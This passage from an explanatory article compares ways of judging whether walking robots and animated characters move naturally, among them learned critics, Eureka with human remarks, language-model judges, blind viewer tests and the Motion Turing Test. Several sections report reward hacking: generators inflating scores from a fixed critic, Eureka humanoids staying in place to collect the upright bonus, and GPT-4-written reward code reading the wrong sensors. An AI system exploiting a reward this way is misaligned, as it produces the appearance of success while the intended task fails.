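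The headline figure looks slightly high for two reasons. Agreement fell to about 80% when the researchers tested the critic on raters whose answers it had not been trained on. An expert also checked a tenth of each batch of answers, and the researchers sent the batch back if the raters matched the expert less than 90% of the time. This catches careless work, but it also pulls everyone's answers towards one person's taste. In a separate test, ten people agreed unanimously on 82% of 312 questions, so tastes may not differ much on these clips anyway.

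The critic also helped to find bad recordings. The researchers paired 120 generated clips with motion capture clips of the same actions from the HumanAct12 collection. People preferred the generated clip in 62.5% of pairs and the recording in only 15.8%, and saw little difference in the rest. The critic's choice conflicted with theirs in one pair out of eight. Anyone training a walker on recordings should therefore have people check them first, or at least use a critic to pick out suspicious ones. However, some recordings got low scores only because an object was missing, such as the chair under a sitting person, which made the pose look impossible.

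The critic's more serious limitation for simulated walkers is that raters always compared four versions of the same action, so their answers rank walks against other walks but not against hops. One of the exercises in the training data was sideways hopping on one leg. Raters could pick a clean hop as the best of its four versions, and nothing in their answers would teach the critic to score it below an average walk. The clips' usual faults also differed from a trained walker's. They included jitter, floating and limbs passing through each other, and a physics simulator largely prevents the last two. A humanoid that hops smoothly might therefore get a good score. The critic also requires a human skeleton with 24 joints, so a designer can't apply it to a robot dog or the flat Walker.

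### What happened when a generator trained on the critic

The researchers then used the critic to improve one of the generators, which had already trained for 350,000 steps. They trained it for up to 800 more steps, now also rewarding it for high critic scores. Five new volunteers compared clips from different stages and increasingly preferred the later ones. Jitter, twisting and floating became much rarer.

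| Extra steps | Average critic score | Clips that match the requested action | Distance from recordings as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 98% | 0.11 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 98% | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 92% | 0.54 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 88% | 0.50 |

After 600 steps, the generator began to produce the wrong action more often. The volunteers couldn't have noticed, because the researchers hid the requested action from them, as they had from the original raters. A clip that was supposed to show someone drinking could win by showing something else that looked natural. A walker trained on naturalness alone could likewise score well by standing still. Stopping at 600 steps would have kept most of the improvement and avoided the increase in wrong actions.

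The researchers also had to cap the score at 12 points, roughly the highest that recorded movement received. Without a cap, the generator produced a few movements with inflated scores, which raised the average while the overall quality fell. Language models can exploit learned rewards in a similar way, and a fixed critic is especially vulnerable because nobody corrects it when new movements appear. The researchers warn against using the same critic to train a generator and evaluate the result, since the generator has been trained to score well on it.

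Small changes in movement can also change the critic's score sharply. This makes the critic good at detecting slight faults but harder to use in training, which works best when a small improvement brings a small gain in reward.

### Written remarks that change the reward

When a rater only picks the better of two clips, the program doesn't learn why it is better. If the rater writes a comment such as "it hops on one foot", a language model can use that description of the fault to change the reward function.

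*Eureka* tested the use of human remarks with a simulated humanoid that had to run. In its usual automatic mode, the program gives the language model GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task. The model writes 16 candidate rewards, the program trains a controller on each, and the model revises the best one using a summary of the training. In the test, the model wrote one reward at a time, and a person watched the result and described it in everyday language. The person made four remarks during the session.

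| What the person described | How the model changed the reward |
|---|---|
| Jumping forward from a squat | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground |
| A duck walk with a low torso | Doubled the reward for an upright torso, rewarded height, and penalized a low torso |
| Hopping on one foot | Penalized uneven use of the legs and fast rotation, but dropped both height terms |
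| The missing penalty for a low torso | Restored that penalty, but not the reward for height |

The researchers then showed 20 students who were not involved in the work a video of the resulting runner and one of the best runner from the automatic mode. Fifteen preferred the runner shaped by remarks, although it was slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 against 7.53. If the students had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. They probably did like this runner more, but they saw only one controller of each kind, and another person's four remarks might have produced a worse runner.

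The published code also shows a problem that the person giving remarks couldn't have seen. The humanoid's sensor readings form a list of 108 numbers. The line meant to detect feet in the air reads entries 54 and 55, counting from 0, which hold the forces at two joints. The foot sensors start at entry 75. The same line also adds up its result over all the simulated robots, so every robot loses the same number of points whatever its own feet are doing. The code therefore rules out this penalty as the cause of the duck walk, though it seemed a likely one from the model's description.

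The rewards for using the legs are doubtful too. The terms for alternating the legs and for using them equally both use only the first two joint angles in the list. In the MuJoCo version of the humanoid, the first two joints are in the waist, and the order here is probably similar. The gait may have improved because of the posture and rotation terms, which do use the right sensors, or because a new training run happened to find a better gait.

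This makes written remarks riskier than they seem. The person gives a clear description, the model replies with a sensible plan, and the code does something else. If the next gait looks better, nobody has a reason to check. A programmer can find such errors by testing each term on a few known poses. For example, a penalty for having both feet in the air should change when the simulated body leaves the floor. Someone should also compare each new version of the reward with the last one, because the person in this session noticed that one height term had disappeared but apparently missed the other.

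Written comments take very little human time. The whole session needed five training runs, while the automatic mode tries up to 400 rewards per task. A full automatic run took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

A generated reward can fail in ways that anyone watching the motion would notice immediately. *PhySA* (2026) examined three humanoid controllers trained with Eureka's automatic method. Over 150 trials, they ended less than three millimetres from where they started. The humanoid stood upright and moved its legs on the spot, which earned it almost all of the five-point bonus given at each step for staying up. It scored 4.73 points per step, compared with 4.37 for a controller that walked. A comment such as "it isn't going anywhere" would have exposed the fault.

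Papers on later automatic systems claim more natural results, but on weak evidence. *STRIDE* (2025) describes Eureka's humanoid sprint as awkward and its own as more natural and fluid. It bases this comparison on sprinting speed and success rates, which cannot establish that a sprint looks natural.

### Language models as judges

The last substitute is to have an AI model make the comparisons instead of a person. The model can do this at any hour and with the same instructions each time, which solves the problem of raters getting tired or changing their standards.

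LAPP brought this approach to robot locomotion in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, it asks a language model for one overall preference between two stretches of movement, and adds the resulting learned reward to a carefully designed handwritten one. They argue that a single overall judgement is hard to give reliably because the model has to weigh speed, balance and smoothness against each other in one answer. Their own system, MAPL, asks about each separately:

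1. The program picks pairs of recorded trials and reduces each trial to a small number of evenly spaced states.
2. A language model reads these numbers and decides which trial is better at following the commanded velocity, which is more stable and which is smoother. It answers several times, and the majority counts.
3. A neural network learns a separate score for each of the three criteria.
4. The program combines the scores and trains the controller on the change from one moment to the next.

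On flat ground, the combined score and the reward are

$$\sigma = 1.5\,\sigma_{\text{velocity}} + 1.0\,\sigma_{\text{stability}} + 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{smoothness}}, \qquad r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}),$$

so the controller gains when the score rises and loses when it falls. On stairs and obstacles, the weight on smoothness goes up to 0.25 to discourage stumbling. Chen and colleagues set these weights by hand. To limit the number of calls to the language model, they update the scores a hundred times less often than the controller.

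They tested the system on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The controllers performed as well as or better than those trained on an expert's handwritten reward with ten terms. The same written instructions worked on all four terrains, which saves work for someone who needs a robot to follow commands.

None of the three criteria measures natural appearance, though. A robot dog could drag one hind leg and still hold its commanded speed, keep its back level and change its actions smoothly, so the judge would have no reason to mark it down. Chen and colleagues measured success by how closely the robot followed the commanded velocity, so their results can't show whether the robot walked this way either.

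The stability criterion may even make a gait look less natural, because it favors a nearly constant body height and very little vertical motion. A similar requirement for steady movement produced the small-stepped trot that Rudin and colleagues found less natural than a gait with more body movement. The smoothness criterion is closer to what viewers notice, since stumbling and jerking are visible, but it has the smallest weight.

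A designer could add a fourth question, asking which of two trials looks more natural. The system would need only another score and another weight, but it is much less certain that the answers would be good. The language model in MAPL receives a few snapshots of numbers, with no view of the robot. If the snapshots fall at the same point in every stride, they may contain no sign of a limp. Asking several times and taking the majority answer removes random errors but not a mistake the model makes every time.

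A model that watches video would avoid some of this. But NextMotionQA, a 2026 test of AI judges of movement, found that they agree with experts on coarse criteria and fail on single body parts. Such a judge might reliably prefer walking to falling, which a computer can measure anyway, but miss a dragged foot or a frozen arm, the kind of fault for which people's judgement is most useful.

Before using an AI judge for naturalness, a designer can test it by having people answer the same questions. At seven seconds each, one person can compare 200 pairs of walks in less than half an hour. If the judge agrees with the person on 85% of them, the true rate of agreement is probably between 80% and 90%. The pairs should include the faults that matter, for example by pairing a slight limp with an even walk at the same speed. The designer should also check agreement on each kind of fault separately,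 because a judge could reach 85% overall by getting every fall right while getting every limp wrong.

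## Testing whether the result looks natural, and what it cost

A learned reward, critic or AI judge that helped to train a controller can't also confirm that people will accept its gait, so the final check needs evidence that played no part in training. A designer can collect it in four steps, and should set the pass mark for each before seeing any results:

1. Measure the task score again. The walker still has to reach its speed, stay up and keep within its energy budget.
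2. Run a blind comparison. People who took no part in the design or the training choose between the new gait and the old one without knowing which is which.
3. If the body resembles a person's, compare its joint angles and forces with those of people walking at the same speed.
4. Push the walker, and try it on ground it did not meet in training.

The task score comes first because a computer can measure it in minutes, and there is no point in having people watch a walker that can no longer do its task.

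### Checking the task score

A controller's score may drop for a good reason. In Eureka, for example, viewers preferred the slower of two runners. A controller should therefore pass if it does what the job requires, such as holding a commanded speed to within a tenth of a metre per second, even if others have scored higher.

In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like walking made robots worse at following speed commands. They used about three hours of motion capture to train walking controllers for three humanoids, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1, and compared each with a controller trained without human data. In simulation, they changed the commanded speed suddenly and measured how long the robot took to reach 90% of its new steady speed, and how far that steady speed was from the command. The two controllers had similar errors for most commands. At high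 speeds, the human-like controller took longer to reach the 90% mark because it had learned to accelerate as people do. On the real Atlas, the human-like controller settled within 0.06 metres per second of a commanded 1.2, and within 0.20 of a commanded 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the training rewarded copying the recordings and how much rewarded following arbitrary commands. The simulated robot's torso wobbled and its arms swung unnaturally when this stage included no copying. When the stage rewarded only copying, the robot fell if told to step sideways, which the recordings rarely showed. The researchers chose an even split. A designer whose gait fails the task check or the blind comparison can adjust a similar balance before starting again.

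### The blind comparison

The two clips need the same body, camera, floor and speed, and the program should decide at random which gait appears on the left. Suppose 20 viewers each see one pair and 15 choose the new gait. If all of them were guessing, the chance of 15 or more choosing it would be

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021,$$

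or about 2%. This is a one-sided figure, which is appropriate if the designer predicted in advance that the new gait would win. Counting equally uneven splits in either direction doubles it to about 4%.

| Viewers out of 20 who choose the new gait | One-sided chance if all guess | Share of all such viewers who might prefer it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 36% to 81% |
| 14 | 5.8% | 46% to 88% |
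| 15 | 2.1% | 51% to 91% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 62% to 97% |

The last column matters more than the small percentages. If viewers choose the new gait 15 times out of 20, nearly everyone might prefer it, or barely more than half. A test this small also misses real improvements. If 65% of people prefer the new gait, only a quarter of such tests would give it 15 or more choices. Detecting that preference 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold would take about 70 viewers.

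An even split also doesn't prove that two gaits look equally good. If ten viewers choose each gait, the share of all viewers who prefer one of them could still be anywhere between 27% and 73%.

Even if viewers clearly prefer one gait, it may still look unnatural, and the result applies only to the clips they saw. If everyone watches the same two videos, adding viewers makes the comparison of those videos more precise but doesn't show whether another training run would produce as good a gait. The designer should train several controllers with each method, choose clips from them at random and show different pairs to different viewers. Asking 20 people five questions each doesn't produce 100 independent answers, because one person's dislike of a large arm swing may affect all five of their answers.

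Testing several gaits also makes a false win more likely. If a designer tests five new gaits that are no better than the old one, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will get 15 votes. When a gait wins after several attempts, the designer should test it again with new viewers.

### The Motion Turing Test

Including clips of people in the test can show how far the new and old gaits are from a person's, which comparing the two gaits with each other can't. For *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 five-second clips covering 15 actions, 500 of people and 500 of humanoid robots. The robots were of 11 models, and 257 of their clips showed real machines, mostly at public events, while the other 243 came from a simulator.

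Software estimated the pose in each video and transferred it to a plain computer model of a human body, so that metal shells and exposed joints were hidden. Thirty raters then scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person). Each rater spent nearly 17 hours on this, or about a minute per clip.

Li and colleagues compared each of the thirty raters with the group average and excluded five whose scores were unusually far from it and who also ranked the clips in an unusually different order. This rule removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones with uncommon taste. Agreement among the remaining 25 was moderate. The average correlation between one rater's ranking and the group's was 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

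| Action | People | Real humanoids | Simulated humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | no figure |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | no figure |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

Robots scored 1.31 points below people for walking, which was among their better actions, and 2.26 points below for running. The simulated clips help to explain the running gap. They came from human recordings fitted to a robot's body, but the simulated runs still scored 1.28 points below people's, so a robot that followed such a reference perfectly might still look robotic. Part of that loss could come from the fitting, and part from using software designed for people to turn the robot back into a human figure. Li and colleagues inspected the software's output by hand, but the supplement to *Towards Motion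 Turing Test* acknowledges that the conversion introduces minor errors. It also notes that all the raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30.

Language models that can watch video made poor judges of the same clips.

| Judge | Average error on the 0–5 scale | Correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain request | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, six scored examples | 1.26 | 0.22 |
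| Gemini 2.5 Pro, guided through posture, coordination and stability | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1.77 | none, as it gave every clip the same score |
| Small network trained on the ratings | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Asking Gemini to reason step by step without that guidance increased its error to 1.60. Both language models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The small network was trained on 80% of the clips and tested on the rest. Its ratings matched the group's ranking more closely than a typical single rater's did, so a designer could use it to screen gaits with little effort.

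Real people's movements scored well below 5. Their walking averaged 3.92, which would fail a pass mark of 4, and their skiing averaged only 3.13. Raters may have avoided the top of the scale, or become suspicious because they knew that half the clips might be robots. The plain figure also lacks the face, clothes and surroundings that normally identify a person. The pass mark should therefore be the average human score for the same action, with the same raters and processing, minus a margin fixed beforehand. With a margin of 0.3, a robot's walk in this study would have needed 3.62.

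In principle, a robot passes the Motion Turing Test when viewers can't reliably tell its movement from a person's. But Li and colleagues asked for ratings of how human-like the movement was, rather than guesses about who was moving. Some of their volunteers deliberately imitated robots, and these volunteers' scores overlapped with those of the real robots. In some pairs of dance clips, the person and the robot scored almost the same. A low rating is therefore a sign of stiff movement, which a person can also produce.

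One newer robot did far better. Clips of XPeng's IRON, released in November 2025, averaged 4.36, above the human average for walking. But these were selected clips of a single robot, and a fair comparison would have the same raters also score people performing the same movements.

### Joint angles and forces at matched speed

People's joints move differently at different speeds, so comparing a slow robot with a person walking briskly would mix the effect of speed with the effect of the controller. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* therefore matched speeds in steps of 0.05 metres per second, from 0.5 to 1.85. The human data came from 22 adults on a treadmill, and the robot was a Unitree G1 running its maker's controller on level ground. The researchers rescaled each stride to run from 0 to 100% and divided forces by body mass to compare the light robot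 with heavier people.

The G1 produced much more of its driving power at the knee than people do, and much less at the ankle. A person's ankle tendons store energy as the body moves over the foot and release it at push-off. The G1 has rigid motors there, which have to generate any push themselves. The differences between its left and right sides varied with speed. In the next table, 0 means identical sides, and a lower overall score means a more even and human-like gait.

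| Speed | Left-right difference in joint angles, robot / people | Left-right difference in joint work, robot / people | Overall divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.83 / 0.81 | 3.37 / 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.83 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.29 |

At the slowest speed, the robot's joint angles were almost as symmetric as people's, but its two legs did very different amounts of work. The researchers suggest that slow walking is hard because the body has little momentum to help it balance. Testing a robot only at a comfortable speed would miss this weakness. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers estimated the robot's torques and had no motion capture or foot-pressure data for it. They also chose the weights in the overall score by hand.

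The study compared the shape of joint movements using correlation, which ignores constant offsets. A robot that kept its knees 20 degrees more bent than a person's throughout the stride could still have a perfect correlation, although any viewer would notice the crouch. Designers should therefore also report the difference in degrees.

Zhang and colleagues compared a simulated G1's movement with a human reference and found that its joints differed by an average of 0.055 radians, or about 3 degrees. They first stretched and compressed time to line up the two movements, a method called dynamic time warping. This stops a slight delay from counting as a large error in pose, but it also hides faults in timing, which viewers notice. The average shift was 69 milliseconds, about a seventh of a step at two steps per second. Zhang and colleagues published the shift alongside the error, so readers can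 judge whether the shift is large enough to matter.

### Whether viewers and instruments agree

The researchers who measured the G1 call its gait visually human-like and treat the differences in force and work as invisible to the eye, but they didn't ask viewers. The G1 was among the robots in the Motion Turing Test, where raters gave real humanoids' walking a score of 2.61. The raters noticed a difference even though the robots were shown as plain human figures, so the ratings and the measurements both indicate at least that these robots don't walk like people.

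It is harder to say whether the measurements and the raters agree on which walk is better. The measurements showed that the G1's gait improved as it sped up, while raters scored running far below walking. These findings are compatible, because the measurements stopped at 1.85 metres per second and the raters saw many different robots. A direct test would be to show raters clips of the G1 at each of the 28 speeds. If the ratings agree with the measurements, the slowest walks should score lowest.

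Instruments can also find differences too small for people to notice. *I-Robot*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a detector that classifies a movement as performed by a person or a humanoid, using only the sequence of poses. Its designers were concerned that a clothed robot on surveillance footage could give someone a false alibi. They built a dataset of 38 humanoid models and 11 actions that people also perform. One branch of the detector processes the poses, and another the changes between consecutive poses. The detector outperformed standard classifiers on that dataset.

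Such a detector does much the same job as the discriminator in Adversarial Motion Priors, which distinguishes recorded movement from a controller's. A walker that it can't identify as simulated moves very much like the people in the detector's data. But it may detect a walker because of a faint vibration that no viewer would object to, so detection shouldn't count as failing a test of natural appearance.

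Viewers should decide whether the gait looks natural. Instruments are better for finding the cause of a poor rating and for detecting faults that matter even when nobody sees them, such as one leg's motors carrying most of the load and wearing out early.

### Pushes and new ground

A gait can look natural on a flat floor because it follows a reference closely, then fail when the walker has to depart from that reference. Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated G1 in *Predictive Style Matching*. They trained one controller for the task alone, one to track recorded upper-body poses at set times, and one with their own method, in which a separate network uses the robot's leg motion to predict what a person's arms, torso and stride would be doing at that moment. The controller is rewarded for matching this prediction, which changes if the robot stumbles.

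| Controller | Difference from human upper-body movement | Falls when disturbed | Time to regain the commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.41 | 4.1% | about 0.9 s |
| Matched to predictions | 0.31 | 4.4% | about 0.9 s |
| Tracking a recording | lowest of the three | 21.5% | 1.8 s |

The tracking controller came closest to human movement when nothing disturbed it, but fell about five times as often when something did. Sideways pushes were the worst, because recovering from them takes the body furthest from the recorded poses. Holding to a fixed schedule therefore reduced stability, but human-like movement didn't have to. Nedelchev and colleagues compared only controllers that each learned one recording, and trackers trained on many might recover better.

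Zhang and colleagues also found that training with human data did little to reduce the simulated Atlas R1's resistance to pushes. They pushed its torso for 0.2 seconds from different directions and counted a fall when it tilted more than 30 degrees or sank too low. It withstood up to 1,400 newtons in the main directions, about as much as it did with the controller trained without human data.

A few successful trials on a real robot are weak evidence that it rarely falls. *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026) reports 20 catwalk trials without a fall, but a robot that falls in 14% of trials would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row. Trials with pushes or uneven ground produce failures sooner, so each one gives more information.

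Varied ground has been tested less. Zhang and colleagues worked only on flat floors. GaitSpan's controller, trained on flat and mildly uneven ground, also walked and ran outdoors, including on sand, without further training. *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (2025) took a more systematic approach from developmental psychology, putting a simulated two-legged robot called Cassie through versions of the experiments that psychologists use with babies learning to walk. Psychologists record whether a baby gets across, how fast it walks and how it adjusts before reaching an obstacle. A count of falls would miss this adjustment, but a walker that doesn't slow down before a step looks unnatural even if it stays upright. The blind raters should also see some clips from these trials.

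### Whether natural appearance is the right target

One objection to judging a machine by how natural it looks is that copying a person may waste what a different body does well. The energy comparison in *GaitSpan* supports this. The extra energy used by the controller trained on human demonstrations was largest at low and middle speeds, and the researchers conclude that the most human-like motion isn't necessarily the most effective for a humanoid.

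The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The demonstration-trained controller spent a good deal of time with both feet off the ground even at walking speeds, which people don't do when they walk. Its gait was closer to slow running, so the extra energy use may come from poor imitation rather than from walking like a human. A fairer test would use a controller already shown to move like people at each speed.

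Robot makers also defend non-human movement on practical grounds. Boston Dynamics' *training a humanoid robot for hard work* explains that Atlas's joints can turn endlessly because the company removed the cables that cross them, which also removed a major cause of breakdowns. TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics reveals its most astonishing humanoid robot so far* quotes the company as saying, when it introduced the electric Atlas, that the robot would move in the most efficient way for its task "rather than being constrained by a human range of motion". The Robot Report describes Atlas walking backwards with a hip joint turned 180 degrees while its torso rotates to face the next job. A person would have to stop and turn round. Viewers might rate this movement very low, but if the designer removed it for that reason, the robot would be slower.

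Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says in Oregon State University's *Robots* that his team tries to understand how walking works and then engineers a machine to do it, rather than copying where a person's or an animal's joints and muscles are. He told Ars Technica in *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm may just seem cool, but a humanoid doing the same dance can mislead people more, because they may assume it can do the other things a dancer can.

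These arguments matter little when a walker has to look right. An animated character that hops when it should walk has failed, however little energy it would use, because it has no motors to protect or electricity to save. Appearance also matters for the catwalk robot, which was trained to walk like a fashion model. Training narrowed the distance between its feet from between 5 and 11 centimetres to less than 2, with occasional crossed steps. Nobody would choose such a narrow base for stability. The measurement shows that the robot's feet landed in the right places, but not whether its walk is stylish, because its designers left assessment by fashion experts to future work.

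The argument about a machine with a different body hardly applies to a prosthetic leg, because the other leg and the rest of the body are human. An uneven gait can load the wearer's own joints and draw unwanted attention, so both comfort and appearance matter, and the wearer's judgement should come before an observer's.

The main argument for natural movement near people is that it's easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues reason that familiar step timing and changes of speed help people anticipate where a robot will go. This is plausible, but they measured how closely the movement matched recordings, not whether bystanders predicted the robot's path any better. Rasch, Wachsmuth and König (2018), in *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover*, tested how people perceived a robot handing over an object. People recognised arm movements modelled on human handovers as more human-like,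 and the difference was more noticeable on an industrial robot than on a humanoid. This suggests natural movement can matter even for a machine that doesn't look human, though recognising a movement as human-like doesn't mean people work better with it.

Boston Dynamics researchers helped to develop the human-like walk in *HuMBLE*, and the company also builds robots whose hips turn all the way round. One robot could do both, walking like a person along a shared corridor and using its full range of motion at a workstation. But people may be watching at the workstation too, and the Futurism reporter who described Atlas's 360-degree joints in *Joint Break* found their freedom of movement unnerving. Before relying on such movements near people, a designer could ask future co-workers to predict where the robot will step next, and measure how often they are right with each style of movement.
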